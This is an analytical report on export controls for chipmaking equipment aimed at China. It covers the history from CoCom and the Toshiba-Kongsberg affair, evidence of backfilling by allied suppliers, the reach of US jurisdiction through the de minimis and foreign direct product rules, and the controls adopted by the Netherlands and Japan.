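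The idea behind the model dates back at least to 1945, when the economist Albert Hirschman argued that concentrated trade gives one country power over another. He also designed the concentration index now partly named after him. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponized interdependence", in which governments coerce others through global economic networks. They argued that a government can do this only if it has authority over the network's hubs. Some of the most important hubs for chipmaking are in the Netherlands and Japan.

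Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, explain power as the difference between what the target gets by accepting a demand and what it gets by refusing and losing access. In their ASML example, a threat to withhold the company's machines is powerful only if China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

A target can use the same logic to decide where to spend its money. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia expected further sanctions and reduced its use of Western finance. The American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94 percent to 84 percent by 2021. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this drop roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, although they warn that the trade data are noisy. China could likewise gain a lot from one mediocre alternative supplier in each category of machine.

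### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the Western allies tried to solve the holdout problem with CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which had 16 members, including Japan (Reagan Library, 1987). Members could veto each other's exports, according to *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of a 1999 House Select Committee investigation into Chinese acquisition of American technology. The veto made it hard for a government to hold out openly, but companies could still cheat, and the allies still quarrelled, most bitterly in 1982 over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

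In the mid-1970s the Japanese toolmaker Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines, then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill it, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. When Soviet buyers hinted at new business in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to do whatever it took to get it. Time took this account from an investigation commissioned by the parent company, Toshiba, which had an interest in confining the blame to its subsidiary but no obvious reason to invent the French sale.

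King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine evaded CoCom's ban on selling machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet Union. The company shipped four nine-axis machines for shaping ship propellers in 1981, for $17.4 million, and four five-axis machines in 1983, for $10.7 million. It told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and gave its own ministry a similar story. The equipment went to a factory in Leningrad that built submarines.

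Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that the real figure was unknown. Even the lowest estimate is more than 30 times what Toshiba Machine charged.

Governments were slow to investigate their own exporters. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, the United States first complained to Japan in 1986. Tokyo rejected the allegations twice that year, the second time using information from Toshiba, and admitted the violation only in mid-1987, after the American press had picked up the story. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines over ten years. Of the other countries involved,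 only West Germany had responded to Norway's requests for cooperation.

So Toshiba Machine's managers seem to have been right that competitors were selling, and this helped persuade them to cheat too. Companies deceiving their governments is different from a government refusing to join a ban, but the incentive was the same, and it persisted despite a formal agreement with vetoes.

### Wassenaar's weaker rules

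After the Cold War, CoCom's members agreed to close it. From 1994 they applied its controls at "national discretion", until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's members cannot veto each other's sales. They promise only to examine exports of goods on the common lists and to share some information about those exports.

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment. The United States was the only member concerned about these purchases. Members had marked only one type of chipmaking equipment as sensitive enough for closer information sharing, and they shared no export information on 97 percent of the listed electronics items. In the terms of the earlier example, the other governments placed almost no value on a working ban,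 so they had no reason to give up sales.

In 1986, China's chipmakers were seven to ten years behind American ones. By 2002, GAO put the gap at two years or less. The United States shared responsibility for this with its allies, because it was approving most applications for licences to export equipment to China. Since 1987, American agencies had not completed a study of which machines China could buy elsewhere. Without such a study, they could not know whether refusing a licence would deny China a machine or just send the order to Japan.

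### American satellites

Critics of unilateral controls often cite commercial satellites. Congress voted in 1998 to put them back under ITAR, the strict American rules for arms exports, after two American companies allegedly helped China find out why its rockets were failing. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts that would require a licence.

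The American share of the satellite manufacturing market then fell, but estimates of the decline vary. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put the share at 63 percent for 1996–98 and 41 percent for 2002–05. The Space Review reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent, and the Hinrich Foundation reports a fall from 75 to 25 percent. These sources presumably count different things. The Air Force figures at least have dates and a known origin.

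Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, makes a good case that the export rules explain much less of the fall than critics assume. Industry statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, so such satellites can hardly have caused a drop that began years earlier. The satellite business also slumped around the turn of the century. American operators such as Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession hurt the whole telecommunications industry. By 2013 the American share was back up to 69 percent, with the ITAR rules still in force.

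Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped its ITAR-free satellite line by 2013. American investigators found that the line's most profitable model had contained American components all along.

Customers did try to avoid American parts. In a Commerce Department survey that Hoffner cites, 257 respondents, or 22.5 percent, said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American space products. The satellite case is decent evidence that controls give foreign buyers and rivals this incentive, but it does little to show that the banning country permanently loses its market. Chipmaking machines are also probably harder to build without American parts than satellites are.

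### The bet of October 2022

When the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, no ally had promised to do the same. Talks earlier in the year had been inconclusive, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*. American officials acknowledged that their controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Companies warned that Chinese buyers would switch to suppliers in other countries.

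The United States had reasons to act before its allies agreed. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were already buying equipment as fast as they could, and long negotiations would have given them more time to buy and to divide the allies. Allen and Benson add that the United States wanted to show it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. In game terms, moving first reassured the allies that the United States would not cheat, but it also made holding out more profitable for them because American firms had just left part of the market.

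The rules targeted 11 types of advanced equipment for which CSIS says there was no foreign substitute. This gave diplomats some time to win over the allies. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was confident that the allies would agree before foreign firms could develop equivalents.

Allen and Benson estimate that China would probably have needed decades to replace the withheld American tools by itself, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have had it "back up and running in as little as a year or two". They don't explain how they arrived at this. A year or two sounds plausible for machines where Tokyo Electron had a close equivalent. It looks too short for the 11 types without a foreign substitute, given their own estimate of the development costs and the years a fab then needs to qualify a new tool. But even a five-year delay would have fallen short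 of the policy's aim, which was to hold China back indefinitely.

The bet that allies would follow the United States seemed to succeed in January 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to introduce their own controls. As a result, there was never a long test of an American ban without allies.

### Did other countries backfill?

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) looked for backfilling in trade data. They followed monthly exports of 32 semiconductor-related products from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. For each round of American controls, they compared products covered by the controls with products that were not, and exports to China with exports elsewhere. These comparisons help separate the effect of the controls from general growth in Chinese trade or in the chip industry.

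After the controls, other economies' exports of the affected equipment to China were 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year, higher than predicted from the comparison. Exports rose by 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan, but fell by 38 percent for Taiwan. The overall increase took about eight months to become visible. The November 2023 controls had a larger effect (74 percent) than those of October 2022 (28 percent). Allowing for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products reduced the estimated overall increase to about 37 percent.

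This is strong evidence that China bought more equipment from other countries, but weaker evidence that those machines replaced American ones. The study found no significant fall in American equipment exports to China, so there was no obvious shortfall for other countries to make up, although American exporters lost market share as the Chinese market grew. The trade data also don't distinguish between types of machine. Much of the European increase was probably ASML lithography machines, which no American company makes. Some of Singapore's exports may have come from American firms, since KLA and Applied Materials have factories there.

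Stockpiling could explain much of the increase. China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, while the Netherlands and Japan were introducing their own rules. Bonnet and colleagues themselves suggest that Chinese firms were buying early because they expected more restrictions.

Company accounts support the same conclusion. CSIS found, relying partly on estimates for 2024, that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the leading Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. If the Dutch and Japanese had mainly been taking customers from American firms, American sales should have suffered. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon.

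Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that toolmakers in third countries have used unilateral American controls to win business from Chinese customers, and that Chinese fabs are designing American machines out of their production lines. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the work. Both would benefit from looser American rules or tighter foreign ones, so the argument needs support from sales data for particular machines.

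There is good evidence that at least one Chinese fab, the memory maker YMTC, tried to replace its American suppliers. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so fear of a future ban was enough to start the search for substitutes.

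## How far American law reaches machines built abroad

Backfilling works only if foreign suppliers are free to sell what American firms cannot. The United States has tried to limit that freedom by claiming jurisdiction over some machines that foreign companies build abroad. BIS makes these claims in the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can have jurisdiction over a machine without requiring a licence for it. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item "subject to" the regulations needs a licence only if another provision requires one. The United States claims jurisdiction over many Dutch and Japanese machines but exempts them from licensing, so BIS could start requiring licences just by editing a list of countries.

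### One machine and four legal grounds

Suppose ASML assembles an immersion DUV machine at its Dutch headquarters in Veldhoven and sells it for $60 million to a Chinese fab that makes advanced logic chips. American parts account for $18 million of the price, but only $9 million worth of them would need a licence if shipped to China on their own. BIS has put the fab on the Entity List with a "Footnote 5" label, which it uses for organisations it thinks support China's production of advanced-node chips.

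The simplest ground for jurisdiction is American origin. The regulations apply to everything in the United States and to American goods wherever they are. ASML's machine is Dutch, so this rule doesn't cover it. But a spare light source made in San Diego remains subject to the regulations when ASML sends it to the fab, even after years in a Dutch warehouse.

The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made machine under American jurisdiction if its controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value. The threshold is usually 25 percent for China and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Under the *De minimis Rules Guidelines* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), parts count as "controlled content" only if they would themselves need a licence or a licence exception for the final destination. If a $60 million machine contains $18 million of American parts, but only $9 million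 of them are controlled, the share is 15 percent and the machine falls below the threshold for China. If BIS began requiring licences for the other $9 million of parts, the share would rise to 30 percent and the machine would come under American jurisdiction.

For some lithography machines, the threshold for American content is zero. One such provision, dating from late 2023, covers older immersion models going to advanced logic fabs, unless the country that first exports the machine has it on its own control list. Under this provision, ASML needed an American licence to sell one of these models to an advanced Chinese logic fab, however few American parts it contained. The decision passed to the Dutch government in September 2024, when the Netherlands began licensing these models itself. Other zero thresholds, from December 2024, apply to machines that contain an American-made chip.

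The foreign direct product rule can apply to an item with no American parts if a company makes it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Since December 2024 the rule has also applied to chipmaking machines that merely contain something made in such a plant. ASML's machine contains many chips, and at least one of them almost certainly came from a fab with American equipment, so BIS has jurisdiction over the machine. BIS still doesn't require a licence, because the Netherlands is exempt.

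American law can also restrict people. The regulation *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR) requires Americans to get a licence, which BIS will normally refuse, before they ship foreign equipment to Chinese companies' advanced fabs, authorise its shipment, or service it there. The rule relies on a strained reading of a power that concerns support for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* calls it a "novel judgment" that helping to make advanced chips could count as such support.

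When the restriction on people took effect in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. BIS has since exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in many friendly countries, including the Netherlands. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore work on the machine in the example, while one hired directly by the Chinese fab may need a licence. The exemption covers only individuals, so ASML's American subsidiaries appear to remain bound by the restriction.

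The restriction on Americans applies only to items outside BIS's jurisdiction. Few new machines containing chips have fallen outside that jurisdiction since December 2024, so the restriction probably matters more for older equipment.

The outcome would be different if an ASML subsidiary in Malaysia shipped the machine:

| Legal ground | ASML ships from Veldhoven | A subsidiary ships from Malaysia |
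|---|---|---|
| American origin | Not met | Not met |
| De minimis, 25 percent | Not met, at 15 percent | Not met, at 15 percent |
| De minimis, zero | No American licence needed | Licence needed if the machine contains an American-made chip |
| Foreign direct product | Jurisdiction, but no licence needed | Licence needed |
| American persons | ASML's American engineers exempt | ASML's American engineers exempt |

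So American law covers the machine in the example twice over and still leaves the sale to the Dutch government.

### From Huawei to chipmaking equipment

The foreign direct product rule existed for decades before it became important to the chip industry. The old version applied mainly to foreign goods that were on a national security control list. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a much broader version for a single company, Huawei. According to the bureau's guidance, the main expansion took effect on 17 August of that year.

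Huawei designed its own phone processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so neither the chips nor the customer was American. But TSMC used American machines, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* cover anything from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is a product of listed American technology. They required a licence if Huawei was a party to the transaction, or if the item would go into something Huawei made or ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers.

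In February 2022, BIS reused the design for Russia and Belarus. In October, it added versions for advanced chips, supercomputers and Chinese organisations labelled "Footnote 4" on the Entity List. Learn Export Compliance, a training firm, describes the Footnote 4 version as the Huawei approach applied to more companies.

These rules were much better suited to chips than to chipmaking machines, because nearly every fab has American equipment. Lithography machines are assembled in Veldhoven, where it is less obvious that any essential equipment is a product of American technology. BIS said in late 2024 that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on American technology or on chips made with it.

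The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued on 2 December, addressed this with two new rules:

- The countrywide equipment rule applies to the most advanced machines, including EUV and newer immersion DUV, going to anyone in China. It also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.
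- The Footnote 5 rule applies to a much wider range of chipmaking equipment, including older immersion machines, but only if a company with the Footnote 5 label is involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, and according to its slides, 16 organisations have the Footnote 5 label. Both rules require "knowledge" of where the machine is going, which includes having reason to know.

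The two rules are so broad because they depend on whether a machine contains a chip made with American equipment. BIS tells exporters to treat a single chip in a listed machine as a red flag that the rule applies, and to resolve it before shipping. To show that none of the chips were made with American equipment, an exporter would have to trace every chip through several factories, because BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making a chip. CSIS concludes that "effectively all chips on earth" count as American under the rule. This is slightly imprecise, because BIS distinguishes American chips from foreign chips made with American tools, but the practical effect is much the same.

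By August 2026 BIS had also made the rules depend less on its list of companies. The zero threshold tied to Footnote 5 now extends to equipment that contains an American-made chip and is going to any facility in China, listed or not, if the exporter knows the equipment will be used to make advanced logic or DRAM chips.

### Who is exempt, and why

The December 2024 rules exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024), does not include South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export compliance, reports that Japan's exemption was still in place in October 2026.

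Under the countrywide equipment rule, the need for an American licence depends on where the exporter is located. A company in an exempt country needs no licence unless its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in China or another embargoed country. A company in South Korea or Singapore needs one unless that country has equivalent controls. BIS treats controls as equivalent only if the country lists the same item and applies the same policy when deciding on licences.

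The Footnote 5 rule also depends on where the company has its headquarters. For sales by non-Chinese companies to a Footnote 5 fab, it works out roughly as follows:

| Where the machine ships from | Company's headquarters | What needs an American licence |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands, Japan or another exempt country | Any country | Nothing under this rule |
| South Korea | Any country | A short list that includes older immersion machines, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
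| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | An exempt country | The same short list |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | The United States, or another country that is not exempt | Most chipmaking equipment |

The United States isn't on the list of exempt countries, so the rule restricts American toolmakers' plants in Southeast Asia more than Japanese or Dutch ones. An American company needs a licence to ship a fairly ordinary etcher from Malaysia to a Footnote 5 fab, while Tokyo Electron can ship a similar machine from Japan without one. BIS partly offsets this by promising to consider most applications on their merits if an equivalent foreign machine needs no licence.

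BIS says it exempted the 33 countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the authority to control important equipment themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea belongs to Wassenaar but isn't exempt. CSIS also finds that South Korea, like the Netherlands and Japan, has the legal power to control equipment that Wassenaar doesn't list.

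BIS more likely granted the exemption to secure Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Both governments had introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, which did some harm to their companies and their relations with China. If BIS had then required American licences for the same exports, it would have implied that their own decisions didn't count. They would have had less reason to keep their controls up to date, or to share what they knew about buyers. BIS also needs their officials, who can inspect factories and stop shipments in places where American officials have no authority.

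BIS had offered allies the same bargain in its 2022 controls on Russia, exempting those that adopted similar controls. Timewell notes that Japan, by contrast, has no exemption from the rules on advanced chips, Huawei or Footnote 4 companies. This fits the explanation that the United States could rely on its hold over TSMC and Samsung for advanced chips but needed the Dutch and Japanese governments for equipment.

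ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that, in return, the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to try to stop banned machines in third countries. The Dutch and Japanese governments control what leaves their own territory, but their enforcement falls short in transit points like Singapore.

CSIS finds that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The allies also lack end-user controls on Chinese chip companies, so a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker can sell a Footnote 5 fab anything its own government doesn't list and keep servicing the fab's existing equipment. The MATCH Act would end this arrangement for allies that don't match American controls.

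### What the United States could do to a company that refused

Suppose BIS removed the Netherlands from the list and ASML shipped the $60 million machine anyway. A legal claim would not physically stop the machine from leaving Veldhoven. According to ChinaTalk, the threats behind the rule are fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. Some of these would hurt the United States much more than others.

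Fines are the cheapest way to enforce the rule. American law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $120 million for this sale. ASML has large American sites, so the government could probably collect. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule, after its two rivals had stopped supplying the company. Fines of this size would not threaten ASML's survival, but a company that kept breaking the rule would face repeated penalties and possible criminal charges. Fines are much less effective against a company with no American assets or business.

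The United States could also withhold the light sources that Cymer, ASML's subsidiary, makes in San Diego. This would be legally simple. The light sources are American goods exported from the United States, so BIS could refuse to license them, even for export to the Netherlands, without claiming jurisdiction over a foreign machine.

For EUV, this would halt ASML's production once its stock of parts ran out. It would also stop deliveries to Intel, TSMC and Samsung, including for the fabs they are building in the United States. The Netherlands already blocks EUV sales to China, so the United States would be threatening its own chip supply over machines that China cannot buy.

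The current dispute is over immersion DUV machines, where the American threat is weaker. According to ChinaTalk, the lasers in these machines usually come from either Cymer or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. ASML could buy more from Gigaphoton, though expanding production and requalifying machines would take time. The United States would then need Japan to restrict Gigaphoton.

A narrower option is to block American spare parts only for particular Chinese fabs. This would cost the United States little beyond Cymer's lost sales and wouldn't disrupt anyone else's production. But those fabs might get lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan or, eventually, from RSLaser in Beijing. This still seems like the most practical way to use American control over components, and it would work best if Japan joined in.

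BIS could put a foreign toolmaker on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American parts, software and technology across its whole business. This would devastate ASML, but it would also hurt American chipmakers, which cannot replace ASML's machines. The same is largely true of Tokyo Electron's coater/developers. Both companies know this, so they might reasonably doubt that BIS would follow through. The threat is much more believable against a small parts maker or trading company whose American customers have other suppliers.

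The threat of losing American customers also varies in strength by product. If the government barred American fabs from buying Tokyo Electron's etchers, the fabs could switch to Lam or Applied Materials, with some delay and at higher prices. For EUV machines, they have no other supplier. The government could apply milder pressure by attaching conditions to chip subsidies, but the fabs would still bear part of the cost.

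| Measure against a foreign toolmaker | Main cost to the United States | Where it is most credible |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Quarrels with the host government | Companies with American assets |
| Withholding all light sources | Lost lithography machines for American and allied fabs | Hardly anywhere |
| Withholding spare parts for chosen Chinese fabs | Lost sales for Cymer | Machines with no Japanese or Chinese replacement parts |
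| Entity List | Loss of the company's machines for American fabs | Small suppliers with competitors |
| Loss of American customers | Higher prices and delays for American fabs | Products that American firms also make |

A large company would probably comply long before the United States punished it. ASML has American staff, investors and customers, and its lawyers would advise against openly breaking American law. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer without being punished. The legal claim therefore matters even though the strongest sanctions are nearly unusable.

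American export law is harder to enforce abroad when a company's own government tells it to ignore the American order. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later. A company that receives contradictory orders has to break one country's law, and it usually has more to fear from the government where its factories are.

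Other countries can also copy the method. CSIS reports that recent changes to China's export control law let the government apply controls to specific countries and to goods outside China. In 2025 China announced, then suspended, a rule that would have required its permission to export foreign products if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. If the United States and China both fully enforced such rules, ASML could need American permission to sell to China and, because of the rare-earth magnets in its machines, Chinese permission to sell to the United States.

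### Reasons to remove American parts

How strongly these rules encourage foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts, as some satellite makers tried to, depends on the threshold.

Under the 25 percent rule, replacing one component can remove a foreign-built machine from BIS's jurisdiction. Suppose the controlled American parts in a $60 million machine are worth $16 million, or 27 percent. If the toolmaker replaces a $2 million American module with a Japanese one, the share falls to 23 percent and BIS loses jurisdiction over the whole machine. The American supplier also loses the sale.

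With a zero threshold, replacing one module does not free a tool from American controls. The toolmaker has to remove every controlled American part, or every American-made chip, depending on the provision. Under the December 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule, it would also have to avoid all foreign chips made, packaged or tested with American equipment. No toolmaker can realistically do this today. A very broad rule may therefore discourage gradual substitution, at least for a while, because removing only some of the American content leaves the tool under the same controls.

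But the broad rule also gives toolmakers and others more reason to become fully independent of American technology. BIS can presume that every chip has an American connection because nearly every fab uses American machines. If enough fabs did without them, exporters could rebut the presumption. The companies trying hardest to build such fabs are Chinese, so a European toolmaker that sought chips free of American technology to escape BIS's control might end up depending on China, the country whose purchases BIS wants to control.

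The exemptions reduce this incentive for now. A Dutch company that ships from the Netherlands gains nothing under the equipment rules by removing American parts. But it has a reason to do final assembly at home rather than in Malaysia or Singapore, where a subsidiary may need an American licence.

Companies will be reassured by an exemption only if they expect it to last. BIS issued the December 2024 rules with immediate effect and gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of the equipment provisions, but redesigning a lithography machine around a new light source takes years. A cautious toolmaker that thinks it could lose its exemption would start looking for alternatives early, as YMTC did before any significant American control applied to it.

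ASML's position is unusual because it owns Cymer, the American supplier it depends on most. Buying DUV lasers from Gigaphoton would take business from Cymer. ASML could instead move some of Cymer's development and production out of California over time, keeping the technology but weakening the American government's control over it. The move would be slow and expensive, and the engineers' tacit knowledge might not transfer with the equipment. But repeated threats to withhold the light source would make the move look like a better investment.

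## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls

BIS could exempt Dutch and Japanese exporters from its December 2024 rules because both governments already had their own equipment controls. Getting them to adopt those controls took about five years, from an argument over a single EUV machine in 2018 to national control lists in both countries in 2023.

### The EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a customer in China, reportedly SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content exceeded 25 percent, the threshold for U.S. jurisdiction under the de minimis rule. It didn't, according to one source in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

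The United States therefore had to rely on persuasion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister, according to Reuters. The licence expired in 2019, the Dutch government did not renew it, and the machine never shipped. The American ambassador later confirmed that the United States wanted to discourage such exports, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

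This decision was easier than the ones that followed. The Netherlands needed no new rule, because ASML already had to apply for a licence. Liesje Schreinemacher, a later trade minister, told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that EUV technology was on the Wassenaar list. Bits&Chips (2023) differs slightly, reporting that the list covered lithography machines with EUV's capabilities but did not name EUV. Refusing also cost little, because ASML had more orders for EUV machines from other customers than it could fill.

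It's hard to tell how much the Dutch were persuaded by the intelligence and how much they were doing an ally a favour. Both motives appear in an internal Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020, quoted by CSIS. The ministry concluded that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. It also noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had made an emphatic appeal. But the ministry wrote this more than a year after the licence lapsed, so the memo is better evidence of why the policy lasted than of why it began.

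### The unpublished agreement of January 2023

After October 2022, the United States wanted its allies to restrict more than EUV machines. For the Netherlands, this meant also restricting immersion DUV machines, which ASML was already selling to Chinese fabs. Schreinemacher said in November that the Netherlands would "not copy the American measures one-to-one", as The Japan Times (2022) reported.

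American negotiators had tried the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and then the Wassenaar Arrangement, but neither suited the purpose. According to CSIS, adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out measures directed against any state. Bits&Chips cites a Politico report that the Dutch balked at signing anything that singled out China.

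The three governments negotiated among themselves and, in late January 2023, reached an agreement in Washington that they have never published. Even before then, the Dutch parliament had trouble finding out about the negotiations. In December 2022, two members of the liberal party D66 asked whether the cabinet had already agreed to restrictions and, if so, why it hadn't told them (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, 2022). One of them, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was trade minister by 2026.

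Because the deal was secret, each government could present its rules as its own decision, aimed at no country in particular. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside could hold the three governments to a common licensing policy or a timetable for updates. According to CSIS, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that he expected the deal to leave out services and sales to particular Chinese companies, and to include no specific control on supplies for Chinese toolmakers.

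Japan's rules took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. Chinese fabs used the time to stockpile equipment. A Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of that growth would have happened anyway because Chinese companies were building fabs.

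### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to a CSIS translation. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* counts 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list therefore covers much of the equipment that American firms also make, where foreign suppliers could most easily have replaced sales blocked by an American ban.

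The licence requirement applies to every destination. However, Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but not China. So Japan can truthfully say its rules name no target, while Chinese buyers face a much slower process than most others.

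Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial, according to a Reuters report that CSIS cites, but it has kept extending its control list. In September 2024 it added certain electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor designs, and in January 2025 METI announced plans to add 21 items, including more chipmaking equipment.

### The Dutch order and its extensions

The Dutch rules are in a ministerial order of June 2023, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023). It forbids anyone to export the listed equipment, software or technology from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. Applicants must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

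The order gives military use as its main reason. Advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons, so the government wants to know in advance who will use the machines and for what. The order also mentions unspecified "other, significant" long-term risks to the Netherlands and its allies.

Most attention went to ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, but the first list also covered three kinds of deposition equipment and the pellicles that keep dust off EUV masks. The government has since changed the list three times:

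| In force | Change | Time between publication and entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | First list: newer immersion machines, some deposition equipment, EUV pellicles | Nine weeks |
| 7 September 2024 | Adds older immersion machines | One day |
| 1 April 2025 | Adds measuring and inspection equipment, and some equipment for other steps | Eleven weeks |
| 15 November 2025 | Moves part of the list into the EU's common list | Applied retroactively |

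The September 2024 extension was the most important for Chinese fabs because it covered machines they were still buying. The explanatory note in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) says the order took effect with one day's notice to spare the industry considerable disadvantages. This also left no time for stockpiling. The 2025 extension gave buyers eleven weeks again, but the notice period mattered less. ASML expected no effect on its business, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*.

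By November 2025, the European Commission had added newer immersion machines and several other Dutch items to the list that binds every EU member, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). A future Dutch government could not drop those items on its own. Older immersion machines and most of the items the Netherlands added in 2025 remain only on the Dutch list. National governments also still decide on individual licences, so they may reach different decisions about the same item.

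It is harder to establish how strict the Dutch are with licences. The government expected 24 applications when the first order took effect and 20 a year after that. These numbers are a poor guide to how many machines it lets through, because one licence can cover several shipments. The government told the Tweede Kamer during the 2023–24 session that it had granted some licences to China for the targeted products, although a legal analysis carried by JD Supra in 2023 had expected it to refuse them all. ASML disclosed in January 2024 that the government had partly revoked one licence for its newest immersion machines.

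### What each government can control

In early 2025, CSIS compared the legal powers of the main chip-producing allies. The table uses its findings. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Government | By list | By buyer | By use | By service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, and can add items nationally | No | WMD, some military uses, cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
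| Germany | Yes, and can add items nationally | No | As in the Netherlands | As in the Netherlands |
| Japan | Yes, and can add items nationally | Only buyers linked to WMD or certain military uses | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | Yes, and since August 2024 can probably add items agreed with a smaller group of countries | Only buyers under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of equipment restricted for China by name | Yes, through its own entity list | WMD | None in export law, but other laws restrict work for Chinese chipmakers |

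Each of these governments can control equipment by list, so if an item is missing, the government has usually chosen not to add it. Germany, for example, added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list in July 2024, and officials told CSIS that they did so to align with the United States. But the government had been reluctant when American officials asked it in March 2024 to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China.

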